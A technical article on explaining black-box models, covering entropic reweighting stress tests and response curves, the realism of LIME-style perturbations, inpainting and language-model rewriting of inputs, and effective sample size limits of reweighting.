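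For the covariance of two features (their correlation before dividing by their standard deviations), Φ consists of x_1, x_2 and their product. The targets are m_1, m_2 and m_1 × m_2 + c, where c is the new covariance. Setting c = 0 makes the two features uncorrelated. The weights depend on both features, so the distribution of everything else given those two features stays unchanged.

Targets that can each be reached alone may be impossible to reach together. In the loan table, reweighting can produce a mean age of 45 or keep the original mean debt ratio of 32%, but not both, because the highest possible mean debt ratio at a mean age of 45 is 29%. If a target can't be reached, Amoukou and colleagues replace it with the nearest one that can.

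One method reweights old, labeled records to resemble a new population. It divides each input's values into ten bands and matches the share of records in each band to the new population's, and it does the same for the model's predictions. Matching only the means can leave the two populations very different. For example, a population in which half the values are −1 and half are 1 has the same mean as one in which half are −2 and half are 2.

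### The stress level and the response curve

Adding five years to a mean age and adding five to a mean number of late payments are not comparable changes. Bachoc and colleagues therefore introduce the stress level τ (tau), a scale from −1 to 1. Let t_0 be a feature's original mean, q_low its 5% quantile (the value with 5% of records below it) and q_high its 95% quantile. The target mean is

t = t_0 + τ × (t_0 − q_low) for τ between −1 and 0,

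t = t_0 + τ × (q_high − t_0) for τ between 0 and 1.

At τ = 0 nothing changes, at −1 the mean moves to the low quantile, and at 1 to the high one. Plotting the model's average output against τ gives the response curve. If the outputs are decisions, the average is the share of cases given a particular prediction, such as refusal or high earner. Averaging the model's mistakes with the same weights gives an error-rate curve.

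In the Adult Income test set that Ethik AI uses, the mean age is 38.5 and the two quantiles are 19 and 63. A step of 0.1 in τ therefore moves the mean age by about 2.0 years on the left of the plot and 2.4 years on the right. This difference alone can make a curve bend at τ = 0, even if the average output changes smoothly with the mean age.

The same τ can also require much more drastic reweighting for one feature than for another. Moving the mean age to its 5% quantile, 19, requires ξ = −6.6, so each additional standard deviation of age divides a person's weight by about 750. Moving the mean education level to its 5% quantile requires ξ = −1.5, which divides the weight by less than 5 per standard deviation. Age needs stronger reweighting because 19 is close to the youngest age in the data, 17. At such low mean ages, a small part of the test set determines the result. Even at a mean age of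 25, 14% of the records have half the total weight.

Response curves are also smoother than the model. In the late-payment example, f switches from approval to refusal at two late payments. But when the mean number of late payments is 0.5, 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75, the refusal rate is 0.12, 0.33, 0.47, 0.62 and 0.79. The curve rises steadily because each point is an average over all three applicants, and it doesn't show where the threshold is.

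### Predicted income on Adult

Bachoc and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost on 25,600 records from Adult Income. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each reducing the errors of the ones before. They then stressed five numeric variables in the remaining 6,400 records, using 21 equally spaced values of τ from −1 to 1, and plotted the share of people with a predicted income above $50,000.

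Education stood out, and the share of predicted high earners rose with it. The share also rose with age, mainly on the left side of the plot, where the average age is below the original mean. It rose with both capital gains and capital losses. People with investment losses are people who have investments, and a reweighting that favors them also brings in their other characteristics. The result therefore doesn't mean that losses raise income, and Bachoc and colleagues do not suggest that they do.

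Ethik AI's guide gives exact figures for a fourth model, LightGBM, another method based on successive decision trees. Here the output is the average predicted probability of a high income over 8,141 test records. Education is coded by the level reached, with 9 for a high-school diploma and 13 for a bachelor's degree.

| Stressed variable | New mean | τ | Average predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
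| Age | 19 | −1 | 0.007 |
| Age | 30 | −0.44 | 0.156 |
| Age | 45 | 0.26 | 0.272 |
| Education level | 5 | −1 | 0.094 |
| Education level | 14 | 1 | 0.553 |

The figure of 0.156 is the average for a population with a mean age of 30, including some people in their sixties, rather than for 30-year-olds alone. Romano (2026), in *The Reweighting Principle in Statistical Mechanics*, calls a fixed mean a soft constraint and a fixed value a hard constraint. A soft constraint leads to exponential weights that keep every record, while a hard constraint discards every record with a different value.

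In practice, it is easy to mistake a population with a given mean age for a group of people who are all that age. Ethik AI's *Adult income classification*, a tutorial for the package, compares two people from the test set, whom it calls Bob and Mary, and concludes that people of Mary's age are 13% more likely to earn over $50,000 than people of Bob's age. But the software got that figure by shifting the mean age of the whole test set to each of their ages, so it compares two populations that both include people of many ages.

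The tutorial's other comparison, that women are about 19% less likely than men to have a high predicted income, does compare women with men. To stress a category, the software changes the share of people who belong to it. Raising the share of women to 1 puts practically all the weight on women, so the soft constraint amounts to a hard one. The average output, plotted against the share of women, is a straight line from the men's average to the women's average.

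The location of a bend in a curve can be similarly misread. *Entropic Variable Projection for Model Explainability and Interpretability*, an earlier version of the paper by Bachoc and colleagues, said that the three models no longer associated higher age with higher income above a τ of about 0.25, "corresponding to 34 years old". That cannot be right, because the mean age is 38.6 and any positive τ raises it. With a 95% quantile of 63, τ = 0.25 corresponds to a mean age of about 45. The later version leaves the remark out. Even with the corrected number, a curve that flattens at a mean age of 45 would not show that the model's predictions stop rising when a person turns 45.

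Bachoc and colleagues also stressed education and weekly working hours together for XGBoost. Education influenced the predicted share of high earners more than hours did. At the highest education levels, the share declined slightly once average hours exceeded 52 a week, but not at education levels below 12. Separate curves for education and hours could not have shown this, since each would have averaged over the other variable.

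Curves can also show an asymmetry that a single importance score cannot show. On Boston Housing, a data set of 506 records of house prices, Bachoc and colleagues stressed the average number of rooms and recorded a random forest's predictions. The mean predicted price rose by 6.8 thousand dollars when τ went from 0 to 0.5, but by 3.0 thousand when τ went from −0.5 to 0. Some of the gap may come from the τ scale, because equal steps in τ do not necessarily add the same number of rooms on both sides of zero.

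Ethik AI's tutorial ranks variables by how far their response curves are from flat, and it wrongly treats a horizontal line as proof that a variable does not affect the predictions at all. Suppose a model's output rises with age for men and falls by the same amount for women, and that there are as many women as men at every age. The two effects cancel in the average, so the curve for age is flat although age affects every prediction. The tutorial recommends these curves for checking whether a credit score depends on ethnicity. A flat line would show only that the ethnic groups have the same average score. One group could still score much higher than another among younger applicants, for example, and much lower among older ones.

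### A check against known coefficients

Bachoc and colleagues tested whether the curves recover a known structure by generating a million artificial records with five independent, normally distributed variables. A logistic formula with fixed coefficients determined the probability that each record's label was 1. The earlier version of the paper gives the coefficients as (−4, 2, 0, 2, 4) and the later one as (−4, −2, 0, 2, 4), so the sign of the second is uncertain. The researchers then stressed each variable and plotted the share of ones. The curves reproduced the coefficients' signs and order of size.

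The share of ones starts at 0.50. By a rough calculation, moving a variable's mean to its 95% quantile should raise the share to about 0.84 if the coefficient is 4 and to 0.69 if it is 2, leave it at 0.50 if the coefficient is 0, and lower it to 0.16 if the coefficient is −4. Doubling the coefficient therefore less than doubles the response, because the share cannot exceed 1 and rises more slowly as it approaches that limit.

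This is an easy test. The variables are independent, so stressing one does not shift the others, and the association that misled the outsider in the loan table can't arise. The test also involves no black-box model, because Bachoc and colleagues plotted the true labels instead of a model's predictions. The result confirms that the weights and curves work as intended on uncorrelated data, but it doesn't show how well they describe a trained model with correlated inputs.

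### What it costs to run

The analyst needs one prediction from f for each record, and these predictions are often already on file. No stress level requires further queries to f. Each evaluation of H requires one pass through the n records, so the computing time for p variables grows in proportion to n × p. Bachoc and colleagues timed the method on an ordinary laptop, with 21 stress levels per variable.

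| Variables | Records | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 7.79 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 82.5 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 7.93 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 86.0 |

Ten variables at 21 levels make 210 sets of weights, so each set took less than 4 milliseconds with 10,000 records. Once the model's predictions exist, its complexity does not affect the times in the table. With LIME, a network that needs a second for each prediction would take well over an hour to process 5,000 variants one at a time.

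This advantage depends on having records. If an analyst has the model but no data, Bachoc and colleagues suggest drawing inputs from a "neutral" distribution, such as one in which every value within a range is equally likely, and reweighting those. The analyst must then query f for each input. If the analyst draws each variable separately, the objection that Bachoc and colleagues raise against artificial inputs also applies to this method.

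## How realistic generated inputs are

An artificial input can be unlike real data in three ways. It can combine ordinary values that rarely or never occur together, such as an age of 25 and 30 years of service. It can contain a possible value that lies outside the range of the training data. It can also contain an impossible value, such as a negative number of working hours. An input can have any one of these faults without the others, so an analyst has to check for each separately. Burger, whose half-moon experiment measured fidelity near the case, ran two more experiments on these faults.

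### Rare combinations

Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.95 and each has a standard deviation of 1. In real records, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.95)), or about 0.32. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each feature typically changes that difference by 0.71, more than twice its natural spread. Many generated inputs then pair a high value of one feature with a low value of the other, although each value is ordinary on its own. If the noise has the same correlation as the data, the features move together and the difference typically changes by only 0.16.

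Burger generated data with this correlation, chose 30 points as cases, and drew 400 variants around each at three noise scales. He counted a variant as rare if the data were sparser there than at 90% of real points. By this rule, 9.8% of fresh real points were rare.

| Noise scale | Rare variants, independent noise | Rare variants, noise with the data's covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10.6% | 0.0% |
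| 0.50 | 38.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.00 | 66.8% | 17.7% |

He found the same pattern in a data set of tumor measurements, judging variants by their distance to the nearest real records. A tumor's mean radius and mean perimeter have a correlation of about 0.998. At a noise scale of 0.35, independent noise made 66.4% of the variants unusual, compared with 11.7% for noise with the data's covariance. For radius and texture, whose correlation is only 0.31, the rates were 7.5% and 7.3%. Independent noise is therefore a problem mainly for strongly correlated features, which an analyst with access to the data can identify in advance.

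### Impossible values

Copying the covariance does not prevent impossible values. Burger tested this on five numeric columns of Adult Income: age, education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. He split the data at random ten times, chose 25 people from each split, and generated 5,000 variants of each person with each of three methods. He then counted the variants that had a negative age, gain or loss, or more than 168 working hours in a week.

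With independent noise, 72.9% of variants broke a limit, and with noise that had the data's covariance, 73.2% did. Local resampling samples whole records with replacement from the 150 training records nearest to the person, and none of its variants broke a limit because the real records satisfy them all.

The high rates come from the many people who have neither capital gains nor capital losses. Bell-shaped noise around zero is negative half the time, so the chance of a negative value in at least one of the two columns is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. The measured rates are slightly lower, presumably because some of the 250 people did have gains or losses. Covariance affects how the noise in the two columns moves together, but it doesn't prevent negative values. Even with a correlation of 0.95 between gains and losses, at least one would be negative in 55% of the variants.

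These limits apply to one column at a time, so a generator could satisfy all of them and still produce an impossible person. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a data set with columns for sex and pregnancy. An analyst who shuffled the pregnancy column would query the model about pregnant men as often as about pregnant women.

### LIME's own sampler against resampled records

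Burger's last experiment measured how the choice of sampler changes the explanation itself. He trained a random forest of 100 trees on six columns of Adult Income: age, working hours, type of employer, marital status, occupation and family relationship. He again chose 250 people, and produced about 1,500 variants of each in six ways:

- resampling whole records from the person's 150 nearest neighbors in the training data, which served as the reference;
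- repeating that resampling, to see how much an explanation changes by chance alone;
- shuffling the numeric columns, the categorical columns, or all columns of the reference set, which keeps each column's values but breaks the links between columns;
- using LIME's own sampler, with discretisation turned off.

He then fitted LIME's weighted regression to each set.

Only 0.2% of the variants LIME generated were physically impossible. The rate is low because these six columns don't include capital gains or losses, and because the average age of about 39 is nearly three standard deviations above zero, which makes negative ages rare. In 5.3% of variants, at least one value fell outside the training range. LIME's default bands would probably have prevented most of these, because they keep each value within an observed band. In 4.5% of variants, the person was too young for the data set, which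 covers only people over 16, or had no working hours. Such people exist, so Burger does not count these variants as impossible. Nearly all the variants (99.9%) had a fractional age or number of hours, although the data set contains only whole numbers. A model may behave differently on inputs that are recognisably artificial.

Rare combinations appeared much more often. Burger measured each variant's distance to its 15 nearest neighbors in a separate set of real records, and set a threshold that about 10% of real records exceed. The table's last column compares each surrogate's output with the forest's on the person's 50 nearest neighbors among records not used for training.

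| Source of variants | Flagged as unusual | Top feature differs from reference | Mean squared disagreement with the forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled records (reference) | 4.2% | – | 0.0064 |
| Resampled again | 4.2% | 8.0% | 0.0064 |
| Numeric columns shuffled | 4.4% | 16.4% | 0.0064 |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 4.8% | 17.6% | 0.0066 |
| All columns shuffled | 4.8% | 20.4% | 0.0066 |
| LIME's own sampler | 35.9% | 90.0% | 0.0172 |

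Real held-out records exceeded the threshold 10.1% of the time, more often than the resampled ones, probably because isolated people are seldom among anyone's 150 nearest neighbors. Local resampling therefore has its own bias, which is that it under-represents unusual people.

Shuffling all the columns changed the top feature in 20.4% of cases, but resampling a second time changed it in 8.0%, so part of the difference is chance. Shuffling also moved the coefficients about three times as far as the second resampling did. The shuffled surrogates still matched the forest almost exactly as well as the reference did. Different sets of coefficients can approximate the same model equally well, so a good fidelity score does not establish which feature matters most.

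Fidelity also fell with LIME's own sampler. The typical gap between the surrogate and the forest was 13 percentage points instead of 8, and the average disagreement was larger in all ten splits. Nobody knows whether the reference ranks the features correctly, so the 90% figure is not an error rate. The test also somewhat favors the reference, because it scores the surrogates on a person's real neighbors, and the resampled variants are also real neighbors of that person.

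Burger cautions that the comparison with LIME's sampler does not isolate a single cause. That sampler draws each column separately, covers the whole training population instead of a neighborhood, and generates numbers that no record contains. Shuffling hardly raised the share of unusual variants, but this does not show that separate draws are harmless. The 150 neighbors were already similar to one another, and shuffling similar people breaks fewer links between columns than drawing each column separately from the whole population.

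### Generators fitted to real data

One way to get more realistic variants is to fit the generator to the training data. *MeLIME* (Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues, 2020) does this for several kinds of input. For tables, the generator picks a real record within a set distance of the case and adds a little noise. For images, it uses a neural network to compress the picture into a short list of numbers, changes those numbers slightly, and rebuilds a similar picture from them. For text, it replaces a word with another that occurs in similar contexts.

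Botari and colleagues' clearest example is a network that predicts how far along a spiral a point lies, given its horizontal and vertical coordinates. They explain its prediction at (0, 8), near the top of a turn, where following the spiral means moving sideways. MeLIME correctly gave most of the importance to the horizontal coordinate, but LIME gave it to the vertical one. They attribute this to variants in the gaps between turns, where the network had no training data. Another possible reason is that, by their formula, the spiral also passes directly below the point at a height of about 1.6, where the distance along it is about 2 instead of 32. A large vertical coefficient is then a reasonable summary of the network over a wide area, though a poor guide to movement along the spiral.

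Botari and colleagues also explained a random forest's prediction for one iris flower. The gap between surrogate and forest was about 0.12 for LIME and at most 0.04 for MeLIME, but a single flower is little evidence of a general gain. Fitting the generator to data also doesn't remove every fault. If the generator adds bell-shaped noise to the record of someone without capital gains, half the variants still have negative gains. Replacing one word in a film review produced praise for "elegant technology for wonderful masses", and the classifier's probability that the review was positive rose from 0.71 to 0.82. The odd sentence had exposed a weakness in the classifier, and Botari and colleagues took the rise as a reason to trust it less.

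### Filling holes in photographs

The grey patches LIME uses to cover parts of an image can affect a classifier even if they hide nothing relevant. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, describe a photograph that a classifier labelled "freight car" with a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered this to 0.391. Greying out patches of the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. Agarwal and Nguyen also generated 100,000 variants of 200 photographs by greying out patches. The classifier put about 20.5% of these variants into three of its 1,000 classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood mushroom.

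Agarwal and Nguyen instead used an inpainter, a network trained to complete a picture plausibly, to fill the hidden patches. The classifier's labels for these variants were spread almost evenly over the classes. The explanations improved only modestly. For example, the error in locating the main object fell from 28.1% to 26.6%.

Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, used a newer inpainter called LaMa. They measured realism by the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when the features that a recognition network extracts from two sets of images are more similar. The distance from real photographs was 6.7 for LaMa's variants, 30.5 for LIME's patches of plain color, and 56.5 for the inpainter that Agarwal and Nguyen had used, so the older inpainter was less realistic than plain patches by this measure.

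Lindl and colleagues judged each explanation by cropping the photograph to the region it marked as important. An explanation scored better if the crop was small and the classifier still recognised it. Over 100 photographs, the mean score was −1.63 for LIME and −1.82 for the best LaMa setting, where lower is better. For crops of equal size, this difference corresponds to a class probability about 21% higher in relative terms. Scores varied between photographs by much more than this difference.

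The inpainted version took about 12 seconds per explanation instead of 4, and its repeated runs agreed slightly less than LIME's (0.85 against 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1). Agarwal and Nguyen had instead found that inpainting made LIME more stable. Lindl and colleagues suggest that their inpainted runs agreed less because LIME always gives a hidden patch the same color, while an inpainter fills it in differently depending on which other patches are hidden.

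An inpainter can also put back what the analyst wanted to remove. In one of Lindl and colleagues' pictures, the hidden area covered three rose hips but left slivers of them visible at its edge, and LaMa rebuilt the rose hips from the slivers. The classifier would then give nearly the same output, and LIME would rate the patch unimportant even if the classifier relied on it heavily. Extending the hidden area by a few pixels solved the problem in this picture. The older inpainter had a different fault. When Agarwal and Nguyen used it to fill in the background around a bird, it added feathers and beaks.

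### Rewriting text with a language model

Deleting words at random usually leaves broken sentences. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) still choose which words to hide, but have a large language model fill the gaps while keeping every other word unchanged. They use 20 variants per text, instructing the language model to preserve the classifier's original label in half of them and to push the text towards a different label in the other half. They then fit the surrogate much as LIME does.

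They tested this on 150 texts that the classifiers had labeled correctly, and compared the explanations with the words human annotators had marked as relevant. The score is the probability that an explanation ranks a marked word above an unmarked one, so a random ranking would score 0.5.

| Task | LIME | LIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.510 | 0.681 |
| Hateful or offensive posts | 0.336 | 0.627 |
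| Ungrammatical sentences | 0.255 | 0.598 |

LIME scored 0.255 on grammar, well below the 0.5 or so that an explanation without any signal would score. A lack of signal therefore doesn't account for the low score, although Mihaila and colleagues attribute it to deletions in an already broken sentence providing none. Reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.745 on grammar and 0.664 on the hateful posts, both better than LIME-LLM's scores. LIME's coefficients therefore did contain information about the marked words, and the way the comparison handled their signs may account for part of the gap between LIME and LIME-LLM.

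The scores also measure agreement with people rather than with the classifier. Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn against confusing the two in their survey of explanation methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. If a classifier flags a harmless post because it mentions a certain nationality, an explanation that correctly identifies that word will disagree with annotators who consider it irrelevant.

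Sarpong and Commey also point out that a generator is an additional model whose validity needs checking. LIME-LLM relies on the language model to determine what would preserve or change a label, and instructs it not to use synonyms for important words when the aim is to change the label. Hiding "terrible" therefore tends to put "great" in its place, so the coefficient measures the effect of that replacement rather than of the word's absence. The score also depends on the language model. For the same classifier and sentiment texts, it was 0.681 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.578 with GPT-4.1.

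A language model may also refuse to write some variants. LLiMe, an earlier method that has a language model paraphrase the whole text, produced no valid explanation for 86% of the hateful and offensive posts, probably because of safety filters. Mihaila and colleagues add that language models may introduce stylistic or demographic biases, particularly for dialects. An auditor could then mistake the language model's bias for the classifier's.

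### Whether realism is needed

Critics object that unrealistic inputs make the model extrapolate. Hooker and Mentch show the problem in a simulation where an outcome y equals x_1 plus a little noise. A second feature, x_2, has a correlation of 0.9 with x_1 but no effect on y. They train random forests on 200 such records. Near the data, a forest's output depends almost entirely on x_1, but in the empty corners of the feature space, where one feature is high and the other low, it depends on both.

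Each decision tree in the forest divides the plane into rectangles and gives every point in a rectangle the average outcome of the training records there. A rectangle that covers an empty corner must also include some training records. In some trees, these records have a similar x_1 to points in the corner, and in others they have a similar x_2 but a very different x_1. The forest averages the trees' predictions, so its output in the corner changes with x_2. Shuffling the x_2 column moves many records into the corners, which makes x_2 appear to matter.

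In a larger simulation with ten features, Hooker and Mentch found that with random forests and neural networks, shuffling made two correlated features look more important than others with the same true coefficients. Linear models ranked the features correctly because their slopes are the same everywhere.

Whether the result is wrong depends on what the analyst wants to know. In the first simulation, x_2 has no effect on y, but it does affect the forest's output in the corners. An analyst using the forest to learn what determines y would be misled, but one studying the forest itself would learn something true about it. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) rejects even this second use for explanations of realistic cases. It proposes as a principle that such explanations should not depend on how the model behaves away from the data.

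In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend the use of unrealistic inputs. They distinguish a person's actual characteristics from the values entered into the model. A person's age limits how long they can have held a job, but the model takes age and job length as separate inputs, which an analyst can change independently.

Their example has two features that are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and a model f that returns x_1 and does not use x_2. They use Shapley values, which divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. A feature's Shapley value is the change in expected output when that feature is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the features. Suppose both features are 1. The output is then 1, compared with an average of 0.5. If the analyst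 considers only realistic inputs, revealing x_2 first implies that x_1 is also 1, which raises the expected output by 0.5. Revealing x_2 after x_1 adds nothing, so the Shapley value of x_2 is 0.25, half of the total, although f never uses it. If the analyst instead draws x_1 independently of x_2, the Shapley value of x_2 is zero, but this requires evaluating f on inputs such as (0, 1) that never occur.

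A model that returned x_2 instead of x_1 would give the same outputs on every realistic input, so an analyst who needs to know which feature the model uses has to try an unrealistic input. Janzing and colleagues defend only some kinds of artificial input, however. The analyst fixes the values of some features and draws the others together from real data, ignoring any dependence between the two groups, whereas LIME draws each column separately.

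Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the application, and give an experiment for each side. In the loan experiment, they trained a model to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value. They then set the top-ranked features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when they used the ranking from the Shapley values that break the links between features. This result is partly built into the test, because setting one feature to its average without changing the others also breaks those links. The test is still relevant to applicants who can change one entry on the form without changing the rest.

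The genetics experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. A sparse linear model tends to select one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others, even if they also affect the response. The ranking that preserves correlations gives credit to the whole group, and it recovered more of the 40 genes. But training a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes also improved the ranking that breaks correlations, so a researcher may be able to solve this problem by changing the model instead of the inputs.

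The dispute is not settled. Sarpong and Commey call a model's behavior far from the data "extrapolation, not interpretation". Yet for tables, they recommend by default a version of Shapley values that breaks the links between features. When columns are structurally related, they suggest also discussing the alternative.

Realism can also matter to the people reading an explanation. Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, want altered scenes to remain ecologically plausible so that experts can interpret and trust the explanations. An ecologist learns little about how the classifier would respond to an empty beach if the seal is replaced with a grey rectangle.

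Unrealistic variants are useful for testing robustness, meaning how well a model copes with unfamiliar or faulty inputs. Someone may enter an income in cents instead of dollars, or type 250 for an age of 25, and the lender needs to know what f returns. Burger accepts such tests if the analyst states their purpose, but objects to explanations that claim to describe plausible people while relying on variants that are nothing like them. Even an impossible value can be worth testing if it could reach the model, so a negative capital gain matters only if the application form accepts it.

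## What observed data cannot show

Reweighting cannot produce a negative age or a job that began before birth, because it only changes how much each real record counts. For the same reason, it cannot show how f treats people who are missing from the data. A large stress also makes the result less precise, because it puts most of the weight on a small fraction of the records.

### The range of the records

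A weighted mean lies between the smallest and the largest value. Reweighting cannot raise the mean age in the loan table to 60 because the oldest applicant is 55. A mean of exactly 55 would require giving applicant E all the weight, and entropic projection never reduces a weight to zero, so the target must lie strictly inside the observed range.

When there are several constraints, Bachoc and colleagues require that some set of positive weights meet all the targets at once. They report that this condition did not restrict any of their examples. It is usually easy to meet for a single mean, because the stress level τ moves the mean no further than the 5% or 95% quantile. Capital gains in the Adult Income dataset are an exception. Most people have none, so the 5% quantile is zero, which is also the minimum. With positive weights, the mean can approach zero but not reach it.

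Strong correlations make the condition harder to meet. Suppose an analyst wants to separate the effects of age and debt in the loan table by forcing their correlation to zero. If the mean age stays at 40 and the mean debt ratio at 32%, the mean of age times debt ratio must be 40 × 32 = 1,280. The largest product in the table is D's, at 50 × 25 = 1,250, so no weights can reach the target. Because the table has no older applicant with heavy debts, reweighting can't show whether f responds to age or to debt. A real test set might contain three such applicants, but the result would then depend heavily on them.

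Reweighting can also produce a mean that has no records near it. If every applicant is either 25 or 55, equal weights on the two groups give a mean age of 40, but the average of f under those weights does not show how f treats 40-year-olds.

### How many records a stress leaves

Unequal weights make an average less precise. If the outputs vary independently with variance σ², their weighted mean has variance σ² × Σ w_i². With n equally weighted records, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would be about as precise:

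n_eff = 1 / Σ w_i².

Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, derives this formula for importance sampling, which draws from one distribution and reweights the draws to represent another. In the loan table, the squares of the weights that raise the mean age to 45 sum to 0.239, so the five applicants have an effective sample size (n_eff) of 4.2. If k records share the weight equally and the rest have none, n_eff is k.

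For a normally distributed feature, the loss follows directly from the exponential weights. Measure the feature in standard deviations from its mean, so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The weights that move its mean to d are then proportional to exp(d × x). Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, show that in large samples

n_eff / n ≈ (average weight)² / (average squared weight).

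For such a feature, the average of exp(a × x) is exp(a²/2). The numerator is therefore exp(d²/2)², or exp(d²). Squaring a weight doubles its exponent, so the denominator is exp((2d)²/2), or exp(2d²). Dividing one by the other gives

n_eff ≈ n × exp(−d²).

The 95% quantile of a normal distribution is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so τ = 1 corresponds to d = 1.645.

| Stress level τ | Shift in standard deviations (d) | Effective share of records | Out of 10,000 |
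|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 84% | 8,400 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 51% | 5,100 |
| 0.75 | 1.23 | 22% | 2,200 |
| 1.00 | 1.645 | 6.7% | 670 |

The ends of a response curve are much less certain than its middle. If the model predicts refusal for half of 10,000 equally weighted applicants, the 95% interval for that share is about ±1 percentage point. At τ = 1, reweighting widens it to about ±3.8 points. At the same τ, a data set the size of Boston Housing, with 506 records, would have an effective sample size of about 34.

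Other distributions follow different formulas, so an analyst should calculate n_eff from the actual weights. Suppose 500 of 10,000 applicants have defaulted before, and a stress test raises their share of the total weight from 5% to 50%. This gives an n_eff of about 1,900.

Stressing several features at once lowers n_eff further. Agapiou and colleagues show that, for independent features, the remaining fractions multiply. Moving one normal feature by one standard deviation reduces n_eff to 37% of the records, and moving ten reduces it to exp(−10), or 0.0045%, which is 0.45 out of 10,000 records. The n_eff of an actual set of weights can't fall below 1, so a result this low means a handful of records would determine the whole answer. This stress is as severe as moving a single feature by √10, or 3.16, standard deviations, and only about eight in 10,000 records lie that far out.

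Correlation between features can increase or decrease the effective sample size left after reweighting. If two normal features have a correlation of 0.9, raising both means by one standard deviation leaves an effective sample of 35% of the records, compared with 14% if the features were independent. Raising one mean and lowering the other by the same amount leaves about two records in a billion, because hardly any records combine a high value of one feature with a low value of the other.

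Owen describes a case where the number of records collapsed this way. He wanted to estimate the probability that a software project with ten tasks, each of random length, would take more than 70 days. Such delays were rare, so he simulated 10,000 projects in which every task took four times as long on average, then reweighted them to represent normal projects. The effective sample size was 4.9, and one project had 43% of the weight. He tried other multipliers for all ten tasks, but none worked well. He then lengthened only the four tasks that determined the finishing date and ran 200,000 simulations, which raised the effective sample size to about 7,470.

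This final version also shows a limit of n_eff as a measure of precision. Although 7,470 is less than 4% of 200,000, the standard error of the estimated probability was only about 1% of its value, because the simulation had deliberately produced many late projects. The formula for n_eff uses only the weights and assumes they are unrelated to the outputs. In a stress test on age they are related whenever the predictions vary with age, so a low n_eff is a sign of possible imprecision, not an exact margin of error. Agapiou and colleagues provide an upper bound that does not need this assumption. In large samples, the mean squared error of a predicted share is at most about 1/n_eff, so with 670 effective records the typical error is no more than about 3.9 percentage points.

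### What to report with a response curve

Economists already use effective sample size to check entropic weights. In *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk*, Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2025) start from a central bank's baseline forecast, represented by many simulated futures. They reweight these futures to match a scenario, such as lower growth, and use the effective sample size to judge how far the scenario departs from the baseline. They find effective sample size easier to interpret than the KL divergence, to which it is closely related.

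An analyst should report the effective sample size (n_eff) at each stress level, together with an interval for the stressed average. Bootstrap resampling can provide the interval. For each bootstrap sample of n records, the analyst recalculates the weights that give the sample the same target mean, since they depend on which records were drawn, and then computes the weighted average output. After perhaps a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages form the interval. If many of the samples cannot reach the target mean, the target is too close to the edge of the data.

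Even a narrow bootstrap interval reflects only sampling uncertainty. Bootstrap samples include only people from the original data, so the interval does not account for a missing group that f might treat quite differently.

### Moving quantiles

Changing the records' values instead of their weights lets a stress test go beyond the observed range. A Wasserstein projection moves the records by the least total squared distance needed to meet the test's constraint. Every record keeps a weight of 1/n, so the effective sample size stays at n however far the records move.

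In *Quantile-constrained Wasserstein projections for robust interpretability of numerical and machine learning models*, Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2022) object to using the KL divergence and means. The KL divergence confines a stressed data set to the existing records, so it cannot fill the gaps between them. They also consider it hard to explain to non-specialists. Some theoretical distributions have no mean, because extreme values are too common for the average to settle on one value, whereas quantiles always exist. They add that choosing how far to move a mean is subjective.

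Quantiles are useful because people often describe changes in terms of them. Il Idrissi and colleagues give the example of economists who expect a country's median wage to fall from $2,000 to $1,800 and want to know whether their model will still work. The argument that a mean may not exist is weaker, because a finite test set always has one, although a few extreme values can make it unstable. Quantiles also do not remove subjective choices, since the analyst still has to decide which ones to move and how far.

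Reweighting can also handle that example. Adrian and colleagues treat a median as a constraint on the share of cases below a given value, and a share is a kind of average. Suppose 40% of people earn less than $1,800. To make $1,800 the median, entropic projection multiplies their weights by 1.25 and everyone else's by 0.83. The effective sample size is then 96% of the original. The records' values have to change only if the new quantile lies outside the observed range or the data contain too few people on one side of it.

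The Wasserstein projection of the same change moves every wage between $1,800 and $2,000 to exactly $1,800 and leaves the rest alone. This lowers the median with the least total movement, but it creates a spike at $1,800 and an empty gap above it, where the analyst learns nothing about the model. Il Idrissi and colleagues therefore add a smoothness condition. They describe the new distribution by its quantile function, which maps each share of the records to the value that share lies below, and build this function from polynomial pieces that join up and never decrease. Finding the best pieces is a convex problem, and in their tests polynomials of degree seven or less were often accurate enough.

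Each person then keeps their rank, such as having the tenth-highest wage, so the rank correlations between wages and all other columns stay the same. But impossible combinations can still arise. If the ages in the loan table shrink from 25–55 to 20–40 in the same order, E is still the oldest applicant but is now 40 years old with 30 years in the same job.

### A fire put out by sound

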